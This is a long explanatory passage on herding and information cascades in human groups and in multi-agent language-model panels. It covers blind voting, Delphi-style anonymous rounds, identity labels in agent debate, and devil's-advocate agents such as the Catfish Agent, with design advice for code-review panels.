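In this theory, letting the strongest model answer first makes the group less accurate. If the first agent is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second agent always defers to the first, and so does everyone else. The sequence is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to the 2021 review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts still use a similar order.

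Hiding the early choices is a more thorough remedy. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggested in 1992 that a group may do better if its first members all choose before any choice is revealed, as in a blind round. They also suggested that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

A cascade is based on the evidence of only a few agents, so a little public evidence can break it. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, each of 1,000 people has a signal that is right 75% of the time, and the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Releasing an average of one additional signal to everyone over the sequence raises this to 86%, and releasing ten raises it to 98%.

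Language models seem prone to similar herding. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents from 13 models choose among 48 new songs, using only titles and lyrics. In some runs, each of 720 agents in turn saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. When the software also sorted the songs by popularity, this was true of all 13.

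Models with higher scores on a general capability index departed less from their independent choices. The experiment shows that the same model, given the same songs, can produce different favourites depending on a few early choices. Because songs have no right answer, it doesn't show how often a model would follow earlier agents into an error.

### Seeing other people's estimates

A group can lose information even if everyone starts with an independent answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money for accuracy, so they had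 no financial reason to conform.

Students' estimates moved closer together when they saw one another's, but the group's collective estimate improved only slightly, most clearly when they saw the average. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. A range around the middle estimates had to extend about one estimate further on each side to include the true value than in groups that saw no estimates from others. The students nevertheless became more confident.

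The individual students could still have benefited. For squared errors,

error of the group's average = average individual error − variance of the estimates.

If everyone adopts the group's average, the group's error stays the same and the variance falls to zero, so the average individual error falls. But an outsider can no longer use the spread of the estimates to judge how uncertain the group was.

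Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also improve the group's average. They randomly assigned people to a network in which everyone had equally many connections, a network with one highly connected member, or a control group that saw no one else's estimates. Becker (2018), in a work of the same title, explains that the average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When a few people dominated, the outcome depended on whether those people were accurate.

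The average improved because people with accurate estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 90, 110 and 220, for an average of 140. If the first two keep their estimates and the third moves halfway to the average, the new average is about 127. The average would become less accurate if the people with the worst estimates revised them the least.

Equal influence isn't always enough. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and concluded that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

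### Why votes differ from estimates

These benefits may not extend to a panel that votes. Someone who estimates a number can move partway toward the others, but a reviewer must pass or fail the function. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) shows that when people see one another's votes, the initial majority usually grows whether or not it is right, because people in the minority are more likely to switch.

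In one mathematical model, a minority can prevail only if its members have enough more influence than the majority's members. If reviewers split five to two, each objector would need more than 2.5 times the influence of an average reviewer in the majority. An objector with a clear counterexample might have that much influence, but one that only reports a verdict probably won't.

Exchanging estimates before voting doesn't reliably preserve correct minority views. In one paper's example, a committee must decide whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it, and building would cost less. After discussion, the average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. But two members who had correctly favoured building now estimate that it would cost more than $100,000, so the vote for buying rises from 60% to 80%. The paper concludes that groups that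 must decide by vote are most accurate when their members vote independently.

### Drafting before discussion

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested two ways of keeping language models' first answers independent. In the study's ordinary discussions, one of three agents proposed an answer and the others responded in turn, often just polishing it.

In "all-agents drafting", each agent wrote its own answer before reading any other, and then they discussed as usual. In "collective improvement", the agents also drafted independently, but afterwards they exchanged no messages and saw only the solutions from the previous turn.

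Kaesberg and colleagues compared these methods on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, using agents built on Llama 3 8B. Independent drafting raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points across seven ways of reaching a decision. It helped most with simple and ranked voting and made no real improvement with approval voting or majority consensus. Collective improvement, which works only with voting, raised average accuracy by 7.4 points, from 58.3% to 65.7%.

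These are useful gains, but the model was weak. A single agent scored only 51.7%, or 55.5% when it reasoned step by step, on questions where guessing would give about 50%. Both comparisons were with ordinary discussion, so they don't show whether the agents would have done just as well by voting on their first drafts.

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers, and both methods did make the final answers less alike. But telling agents to be critical of one another made their answers at least as varied as collective improvement did, and it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Variety therefore seems to help more when it comes from separate attempts at the question than when it comes from prompting. Accuracy also tended to fall slightly as the number of discussion rounds before the vote rose from one to ten.

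### One round of debate among seven judges

Independent disagreement can disappear quickly, as it did in Shu's code reviews. In each debate round, each of the seven judges saw the other six judges' verdicts, without names and in random order, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. The table covers the 291 of 600 programs whose verdicts were readable throughout.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Judges' verdicts changed | Majority right | Programs split 4–3 |
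|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% | 10 |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% | 2 |
| Second debate round | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Third debate round | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% | 0 |

Unanimity rose by more than 55 percentage points during the debate, but only two majority verdicts changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong. The number of unanimous but wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22. Nearly all of the change happened in the first round, so limiting the debate to one round would have preserved almost no disagreement.

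The same thing happened in a smaller test on 141 math problems. One debate round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

To find out what caused the agreement, Shu repeated the first debate round from the same blind verdicts but changed what the judges saw. In one version, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications. In another, they saw the other judges' real verdicts without the reasons. In a third, they got no new information and were asked to take a second careful look. The next table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

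| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Blind round, before any second answer | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| No verdicts, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | about 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

Adding the reasons raised unanimity by 4.3 points (margin of error 0.7 to 8.1). This suggests that argument played a small part, although longer excerpts might have had more effect. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in every version. Even when the judges were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes were toward the majority of those verdicts.

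Keeping agents apart therefore isn't enough to preserve their first answers if the software asks them to reconsider and overwrites what they said.

### The programs that dropped out

The 291 programs were easier than the full set. Shu permanently dropped a program whenever any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 programs in the first debate round and 32 more later. In the blind round, the judges had split four to three on 31.1% of those 277, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

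Comparing all 600 blind votes with the votes that survived the first debate round would therefore exaggerate the effect of debate by about 13 percentage points. Shu avoids this by following the same programs throughout. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the first 277 losses, but even without that judge, unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

The loss of programs from the comparison matters more for Shu's outside check, which replaced one judge's vote with a partial test result. This corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 cases before debate and in none afterwards. Replacing one vote can change only a four-to-three decision, and only 10 of the 98 programs that split four to three were still in the comparison. The 8 corrections therefore probably understate how useful an early check would be on a full set of programs.

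Over all 98 of those close splits, the replacement raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.6.

### How much a split vote warns of

The blind majority was right on 65.3% of the programs where the vote split four to three and on 85.5% of the rest, so a close vote is a good reason to recheck the answer. But the 98 programs with close votes made up 16% of the total and contained about 34 of the 107 wrong majorities. A developer who rechecked only those programs would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

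Treating any dissent as a warning catches more errors but is much less selective. Among the 291 programs that Shu followed through the debate, two thirds of the blind majorities that were wrong had a dissenter, but so did most of those that were right. By Shu's figures, the majority was wrong on about 9% of the programs with any dissent and 7% of those without. The difference might have been larger if the most contested programs had not dropped out. Even so, the size of the split seems more informative than whether anyone dissented.

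### Storing the first answers and using them

A developer can get most of the benefit of a blind round by saving each agent's answer where no later step can overwrite it. Each agent should receive the question in a separate call and answer with a verdict, its reasons and its confidence. If agents have to post to a shared conversation, the software can hold back every answer until the last one arrives.

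The reasons should include anything another program or person could check. For the median function, that is the input that exposes the bug, along with the actual and expected outputs. Agents should also state their confidence before they see each other's answers, because confidence reported later may reflect agreement more than evidence, as it did for the students in Zurich.

If a reply is unreadable, the developer should repeat the original request and record the failure, because discarding the question would tend to remove the cases where the panel most needs help. Shu suggests treating repeated failures as a sign that a question is contested, though one unreliable model caused most of the failures in that experiment.

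The developer should then run any outside checks before asking the agents to reconsider, alone or together. Running the objectors' example takes a moment and settles the question, so the result shouldn't count as just one vote among seven. Passing a few tests is weaker evidence, since the bug may appear only on inputs the tests don't cover. If checks take a lot of time or compute, the developer should start with the closest votes.

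Shu also tried letting the tests overrule the panel. Overruling only close votes corrected two of the 291 blind decisions and spoiled none. After debate, no suitable close votes remained, and letting the tests overrule any decision spoiled two verdicts for every one it corrected. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate why the first vote is worth keeping even if the panel goes on to debate, because it shows where an override is more likely to help.

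If discussion follows, each agent's prompt should include its own first answer, which makes most models less likely to abandon it. The final report should give the votes from before and after discussion. For example, "Passed 7–0 after discussion, 5–2 before" shows that two agents dropped their objections, and the stored reasons show what those objections were. If no agent refuted the objectors' example, an engineer reading the report should treat the objection as still open.

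### Mistakes the whole panel makes

A blind round prevents agents from copying one another's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake independently. In 8 of the 24 cases in which Shu's blind majority was wrong, all seven judges were wrong from the start, so there was no correct minority to protect and no disagreement that could have led the developer to suspect an error.

Shared errors also reduce the advantage of voting simultaneously. The earlier example model is right 70% of the time overall but is misled by a quarter of the questions. The majority of seven copies is right about 75% of the time if they vote simultaneously, and about 72% of the time if they answer in turn by the same rules as before. The difference is only 3 percentage points, compared with 12 when errors were independent.

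Finding these errors takes evidence from outside the panel, such as tests, source documents or a human reviewer. A developer who sends only split votes for checking will miss any mistake that every agent makes. A random sample of the unanimous verdicts is therefore worth checking too, and it also gives an estimate of how often the panel is unanimously wrong.

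## Hiding who said what: anonymous rounds and the Delphi method

After storing the blind verdicts on the median function, the developer may let the seven reviewers read one another's reasons. The prompt can name or omit the author of each reason, and it can also mark which verdict is the reader's own. Such labels can change what agents do. Hu and Qu, for example, found that models adopted a wrong answer more often when it seemed to come from "expert professors". Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, began working on the same problem with human experts in the 1950s.

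### Questionnaires instead of a meeting

Their solution, the Delphi method, replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an early trial, which aimed for the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could give. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, usually with a number.
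2. A mediator sends everyone a summary that doesn't say who gave which answer. It usually contains the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts answer again, and the mediator may repeat the cycle several times.
4. A statistic of the final answers, usually their median, becomes the group's answer.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains that anonymity limits the influence of dominant members and the controlled summary keeps out irrelevant talk. The statistical answer reduces the pressure to conform, which Dalkey illustrates with Asch's experiments. The experts don't have to endorse a consensus and can still disagree at the end.

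The median is also guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the answers. But this compares the median with a typical member's answer, so it doesn't protect the one member whose answer is much closer.

An early version of the method did give such a member a chance to explain. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four rounds of questionnaires in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers is invited to defend it or reconsider. But only the dissenters have to justify themselves, and some may take the request as a hint to give in.

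### Toward the truth or toward the median

Dalkey's team tested the method on students, using questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions. For each question, one group held a discussion and the other filled in four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

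In another experiment, 23 people gave estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The new median was more accurate on 8 of the 20 questions, less accurate on 4 and unchanged on 8. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8.

Over 287 questions, second-round medians were slightly more accurate than first-round medians. Individual answers improved much more, and Dalkey attributes much of that improvement to people with extreme answers moving toward the median. Most extreme answers were wrong, so this movement helped on average, but it would make a correct extreme answer worse.

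How much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the true value as well as from the median. Since they couldn't see the true value, what they knew must have affected how firmly they held their estimates. Becker and colleagues later found the same kind of effect in networks, where people with accurate estimates revised them less.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the existing Delphi experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups whose separate answers were simply combined; they were less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. These tallies don't show how large the gains were. The review also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having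 a structured process.

Many of the laboratory versions differed from real Delphi studies in the members' expertise and in what the feedback contained. Rowe and Wright suggested that a Delphi study run to its ideal specifications might do better, and called for research on how members change their judgments. After three decades of experiments, it was therefore still unclear whether Delphi moves members toward the truth or toward the group's median.

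RAND had also published a much harsher verdict in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had no scientific validation, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. More recently, Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, argue that defining consensus by a percentage of agreement can suppress minority insights, and that the mediator's wording affects how views are reported back to the panel. Their alternative considers the experts' reasons as well as their ratings. If ratings differ only because the experts have different conditions in mind, the result is a "conditional consensus" that states those conditions.

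Dalkey's team tested Delphi with numerical estimates. A panel that passes or fails code has less to gain from the method, because the median of seven verdicts is just the majority verdict. *The Crowd Classification Problem* explained that showing people one another's votes also tends to enlarge the initial majority.

### Replacing the experts with language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have run Delphi studies with language models as the experts. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used one small model in many roles to explore the future of generative AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to estimate probabilities for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy.

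Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. Their standard panel has five copies of one model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. All five receive the same evidence, and each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarizes the numbers, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without saying who said what. The panelists then revise their estimates, and the mean or median of the final estimates becomes the panel's answer.

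In the tests with known outcomes, panels predicted how often AI agents had succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

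The panels answered only once, so these results don't show the effect of anonymous feedback. The correlations also partly reflect easy distinctions. In one of the three sets, agents patched most flaws but detected almost none, so a panel could score well just by telling patching tasks from detection tasks. Within each type of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. In the first study, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with an AI model's help. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8.

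Agreement was weaker for open-ended numbers and distant forecasts. When asked how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks with help from a very capable model, the human experts gave a median answer of 30, GPT-5.1 a median of 27 and Claude a median of 175. Both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts estimated 120. None of these comparisons shows who was right.

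The personas added little variety. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After one mediated round, the difference between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Each panel used only one model, so the study doesn't show whether a shared summary would also bring different models' estimates closer together.

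Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and from disagreement between models. Final-round answers may be close together only because the panelists have read the same summary.

### How a summary can erase the right answer

A question in the ransomware study about the average ransom from an attack shows how this can go wrong. According to the worksheet, victims paid in 30% of successful attacks, and the average payment was $550,000. Panelists could start from the $550,000 or multiply it by 30% to get $165,000, the average over all successful attacks.

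The human experts gave the average payment when victims pay. Lorenz and Fritz treat this as the correct reading, but the wording was ambiguous enough that the other reading is defensible. In the Claude panel, one panelist started from $550,000 and four started from $165,000. With the least capable AI model in the study, one panelist estimated $575,000 and the others estimated between $170,000 and $180,000.

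The mediator reported the lowest, average and highest estimates and said that one expert's was notably higher. That expert then cut its estimate to $275,000 and wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

The table shows what the panel would answer in four situations. The second row assumes that the other four kept their estimates. The third row is hypothetical and assumes that two of them accepted the outlier's reading after seeing the reason for it.

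| Situation | Five estimates, in thousands of dollars | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 575, 180, 175, 170, 170 | 254 | 175 |
| The outlier moves toward the others | 275, 180, 175, 170, 170 | 194 | 175 |
| Two others accept the outlier's reason | 575, 550, 550, 170, 170 | 403 | 550 |
| First round with a clearer question | 580, 575, 575, 565, 560 | 571 | 575 |

The median in the first row is 175, and it would be the same if the outlier had answered 180 or 5 million. The quartiles, 170 and 180, don't reveal the outlier either. A traditional summary of median and quartiles would therefore have given the other four no sign that anyone read the question differently. The mean shows that something is unusual, but it doesn't show what.

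A reason can change the result because the other panelists can check it against the worksheet. In this example, two of them have to accept it, because if only one did, the median would rise only from 175 to 180.

The mediator couldn't pass on the outlier's reason because the outlier never submitted it. The Claude panelists considered the choice between $550,000 and $165,000 in their reasoning traces (the text a model produces before it answers) but left it out of the rationales they submitted.

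In the GPT-5.1 panel, which had also split four to one, at least one panelist did write out the calculation with the 30%. The outlier kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably confused the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Anyone reading the results could therefore still see the disagreement, although one panelist holding out against four can't move a median. These are single cases from two different models, so the written calculation may not explain the difference.

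When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask how much victims pay when they do pay, all ten panelists gave estimates within 6% of $550,000. The models could use the right reading once someone stated it. They might give less weight to the same point if it came from one anonymous panelist in a summary.

The Claude outlier gave way because its number was far from the other panelists' numbers, even though it knew nothing about their personalities. Bertolotti and Mari had assumed that such a bandwagon effect would be negligible among language models, because the models do not differ in strength of personality.

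### Telling an agent which answer is its own

Even when peers have no names, a debate prompt usually tells an agent which earlier answer was its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, examined the effect of that label. They extended the model from their *Debate or Vote*, in which an agent keeps a score for each answer and adds a point whenever it sees someone give that answer. In the new version, an agent adds a weight w_self for its own earlier answer and w_peer for a peer's. When the two disagree,

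chance of adopting the peer's answer = (score for the peer's answer + w_peer) / new total score

chance of keeping its own answer = (score for its own answer + w_self) / new total score.

Suppose an objector has a score of 3 for "faulty" and 2 for "sound", and reads one peer's verdict of "sound". If it gives its own answer and its peer's a weight of 1 each, it keeps its verdict with probability 4/7 (57%) and switches with probability 3/7 (43%). If it gives its peer's answer a weight of 1.5 and its own 0.5, both probabilities are 3.5/7 (50%), so it is as likely to switch as to stay, even though its own evidence favours staying.

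The gap between the two probabilities, switching minus keeping, therefore has two parts:

gap = (score for the peer's answer − score for its own) / new total + (w_peer − w_self) / new total.

The first part reflects what the agent believes about the question, and the second reflects whose answer it is. Choi and colleagues isolate the second part by subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with them, and they call the result the identity bias coefficient. It is positive if the labels push an agent toward its peer's answer and negative if they push it toward its own. In the example it is 1/7, or about 0.14.

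Removing the labels requires changing only the prompt. The standard prompt presents one response as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt presents both as opinions from agents, in random order, without marking which is the agent's own.

Choi and colleagues ran this comparison for five models on four tests, each time using five copies of one model, with each copy seeing one peer. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and both exceptions came from Mistral-7B. The table shows what agents did on medical exam questions when their peer disagreed.

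| Model | Adopted peer's answer, labels | Kept own answer, labels | Adopted peer's answer, no labels | Kept own answer, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024, a large effect for a small change in wording. But a gap near zero doesn't show that the agents judged the arguments on their merits. When two copies of a model disagree and nothing marks which response is whose, an agent can't favour itself or its peer. Even choosing at random would produce a gap near zero, because the agent would pick its own answer about half the time.

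For the same reason, any gap that remains without labels is probably chance. Llama's gap was 15.7 points, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. Nine of the 20 coefficients are smaller than that, so the overall lean toward peers is more convincing than the figure for any one model and test.

The bias was smaller when the agents had different personas and larger in a second round of debate. The effect of more peers is less clear. Choi and colleagues write that the bias can compound as peers are added, but in their own test with Qwen2.5-7B, the coefficient was lower on every set of questions with four disagreeing peers than with one. Perhaps four opposing answers were already so persuasive that the labels made less difference.

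### Fewer harmful revisions, similar accuracy

Comparing harmful and beneficial revisions is a better test of whether anonymity helps. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate of harmful revisions by 64.3% and the rate of beneficial ones by 14.9%, in relative terms. For example, if 70% of right agents and 90% of wrong ones had switched to their peer's answer with labels, about 25% and 77% would switch without them. Harmful revisions also fell proportionally more than beneficial ones in most of the other cases.

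Choi and colleagues found that the panels' final accuracy was largely the same with and without labels, even though removing them looks helpful to a correct minority. They made this comparison on all four tests for GPT-OSS-20B and the two Qwen models.

One possible reason is that deferential agents can swap answers. If a right agent and a wrong agent each adopt the other's answer, the vote stays the same. Stopping the swap therefore prevents one harmful revision and one beneficial one without changing the vote. The labels also make no difference on questions where the agents already agree.

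Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model, anonymity can't be expected to raise accuracy. Their proof relies on the same assumptions as the proof in *Debate or Vote*, so it doesn't rule out gains in a panel whose agents check one another's arguments.

Anonymity can also hurt in individual cases. Choi and colleagues examined five questions where a Llama agent started with the right answer and kept it only when the prompt had identity labels. Without the labels, the agent weighed the responses equally and settled on a wrong answer in four cases, and in the fifth it wrote at length without giving a final answer. The researchers selected these cases because anonymity had failed, so the cases don't show how often it fails.

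### The count is still visible

Anonymity removes rank, reputation and the label on an agent's own answer, but an agent can still count how many others disagree. Suppose the objector, with scores of 3 for "faulty" and 2 for "sound", sees all seven blind verdicts without labels, five to pass and two to fail. It gives each verdict a weight of 1, which raises its scores to 5 for "faulty" and 7 for "sound". Its chance of reporting the bug falls from 60% to 42%, even though it has no bias toward any agent.

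Experiments on real models also suggest that models can conform even when names are hidden. Shu's seven judges saw verdicts without names and in random order, but still became almost unanimous after one round. Hu and Qu's models gave up correct answers after reading repeated statements that had no speaker.

A mediator could hide the count as well by listing each verdict once, with the best reason for it. The two objectors' failing input would then appear beside the best argument for passing the function, and a reviewer could compare them. But the count is also evidence, and most minority views are wrong. Hiding it makes much more sense when the reasons are easy to check than when the agents can offer only impressions.

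Names can also carry useful information, such as which agent is an expert. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving one agent a doctor persona on the medical questions. Anonymity reduced the rate at which other agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and a general assistant's answer from 64% to 43%. Both rates fell by about a third, so anonymity did not reduce the doctor's influence proportionally more than the general assistant's.

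However, the doctor had no special influence to lose, since both personas were about 80% accurate when working alone. The exact percentages also match 12 of 23 cases for the doctor and 9 of 14 for the assistant, so the samples may have been tiny. A panel with one much stronger model could lose more by hiding which answer was that model's.

### Passing on dissent through an AI

People in a group may stay silent for fear of how others will react, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking when the group is small. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried using an AI to relay objections. They put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "senior" members in the majority and one "junior" member who disagreed. The junior member could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded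 it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had written itself, so the others couldn't tell which of its messages came from the junior member.

Junior members took part more with the relay, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The experiment measured the members' experience, so it doesn't show whether groups with a relay made better decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system may lead a group to discount or overlook human dissent.

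### Running an anonymous round

For the seven reviewers, the developer can remove names and model labels, shuffle the verdicts and send the same list to everyone. The rationales may need editing too, because they could reveal who wrote them. In the ransomware study, about 19% of GPT-5.1's rationales and 10% of Claude's mentioned the panelist's own role or background.

Each reviewer's own verdict should stay in the list. Ni and Zou found that most models gave in more often when their first answer was hidden, whereas Choi and colleagues left it in place and removed only the label. The safest choice may differ between models. On school math problems, Mistral-7B kept its own answer less often without labels (45.9%) than with them (53.5%). A developer can use the panel's test questions to compare prompts that label the model's own answer, leave it unlabelled or omit it.

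If a mediator summarizes the discussion, it should copy any checkable evidence in full. The other five reviewers can test "For the list 1, 2 the function returns 1, but the median is 1.5", whereas "Two reviewers had concerns about rounding" would give them little reason to look again. Each reviewer should also state how it read the question and what it assumed, since a mediator can't pass on an assumption that appears only in the reviewer's reasoning trace.

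## Adding a devil's advocate or asking agents to dissent

An anonymous round can relay an objection only if a reviewer has raised one. Two reviewers caught the bug in the median function, but in a third of the cases where Shu's blind majority was wrong, all seven judges had agreed on the wrong answer from the start. A developer who worries about such cases may want to add a devil's advocate or ask agents to dissent.

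One way to preserve correct minority views is to add a devil's advocate, an agent assigned to argue against the favoured answer regardless of its own answer. Another is to seek genuine dissenters, agents that reach a different answer on their own, for example by mixing models that make different mistakes. The developer can also instruct every agent to state any disagreement, or to keep its answer until it has a good reason to change it.

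### Assigned and genuine dissent among people

From 1587 the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against candidates for sainthood, and researchers later tested the role in business decisions. Charles Schwenk pooled their experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes the usual alternative in this research as expert advice without conflict. The advocate did better than unopposed advice, but that leaves open whether it can replace a member who really disagrees.

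In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment comparing sincere dissent with a devil's advocate. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favoured a low amount, and the comments they read from the others were scripted. In some groups one commenter favoured a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical wording in both cases. Participants who faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original position.

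Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three versions of a devil's advocate. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of the assigned argument, or knew it was the same. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, they listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate, including the one in which participants knew the advocate believed the argument. The three versions didn't differ from one another.

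The "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the difference came from what participants believed about the speaker. Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and solutions but did not measure whether anyone reached a right answer.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. They asked 201 employees and managers which of several options they preferred, then formed groups of three that either agreed or contained a minority. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. People tend to look for information that supports the option they have chosen, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than the advocate did. The members' confidence explained an important part of the effect.

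More conflict isn't always better. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of initial disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

### A minority that never wavers

A devil's advocate keeps objecting because someone told it to, and persistence can itself be persuasive. *Moscovici et al. (1969)* describes a classic experiment in which 172 people, in groups of six, judged the colour of 36 blue slides. When two accomplices in a group called every slide green, the other four members answered green 8.42% of the time. When the accomplices said green 24 times and blue 12 times, the others answered green only 1.25% of the time.

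The consistent minority was plainly wrong but still changed some people's answers, although more than nine in ten stayed the same. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that such a minority influenced private responses as well as public ones. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* explains that the psychologist Serge Moscovici came to regard consistency as the most important part of how a minority behaves. A developer who tells a devil's advocate never to back down is using a technique that can also spread mistakes.

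### The Catfish Agent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built a devil's advocate called the Catfish Agent for panels of language models that answer medical questions. They had found that two earlier panel systems settled on a diagnosis without real discussion on 61% to 89% of the hard questions they examined. The name comes from a story that putting a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving.

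A moderator first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced, which determines how freely the advocate can act:

1. In a basic case, the moderator drafts a diagnosis alone. The Catfish Agent looks for gaps in the reasoning and comments if it finds any, and the moderator then decides.
2. In an intermediate case, several specialist agents first write independent diagnoses. The Catfish Agent follows their discussion from within an assigned specialty and challenges weak reasoning or missed possibilities.
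3. In an advanced case, several teams work in sequence, each passing its report to the next. The Catfish Agent can join any of them in a medical role that it chooses itself.

The devil's advocate asks gentle questions when the agents have little evidence, and openly disputes their reasoning when they agree quickly and uncritically. An intermediate discussion ends when two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement, or when it reaches a round limit.

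With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, the Catfish system averaged 45.2% on nine sets of hard medical questions, while o3-mini alone averaged 28.0%. This compares a whole team with a single answer, so the advocate may account for only part of the gain. With GPT-4o, the Catfish system scored 50% on the MedQA exam questions and 28.8% on medical questions from MMLU, while an automatically designed workflow called AFlow scored 48% and 38.4%. On three sets of 50 questions with images, the Catfish system beat the next best method by one to three questions.

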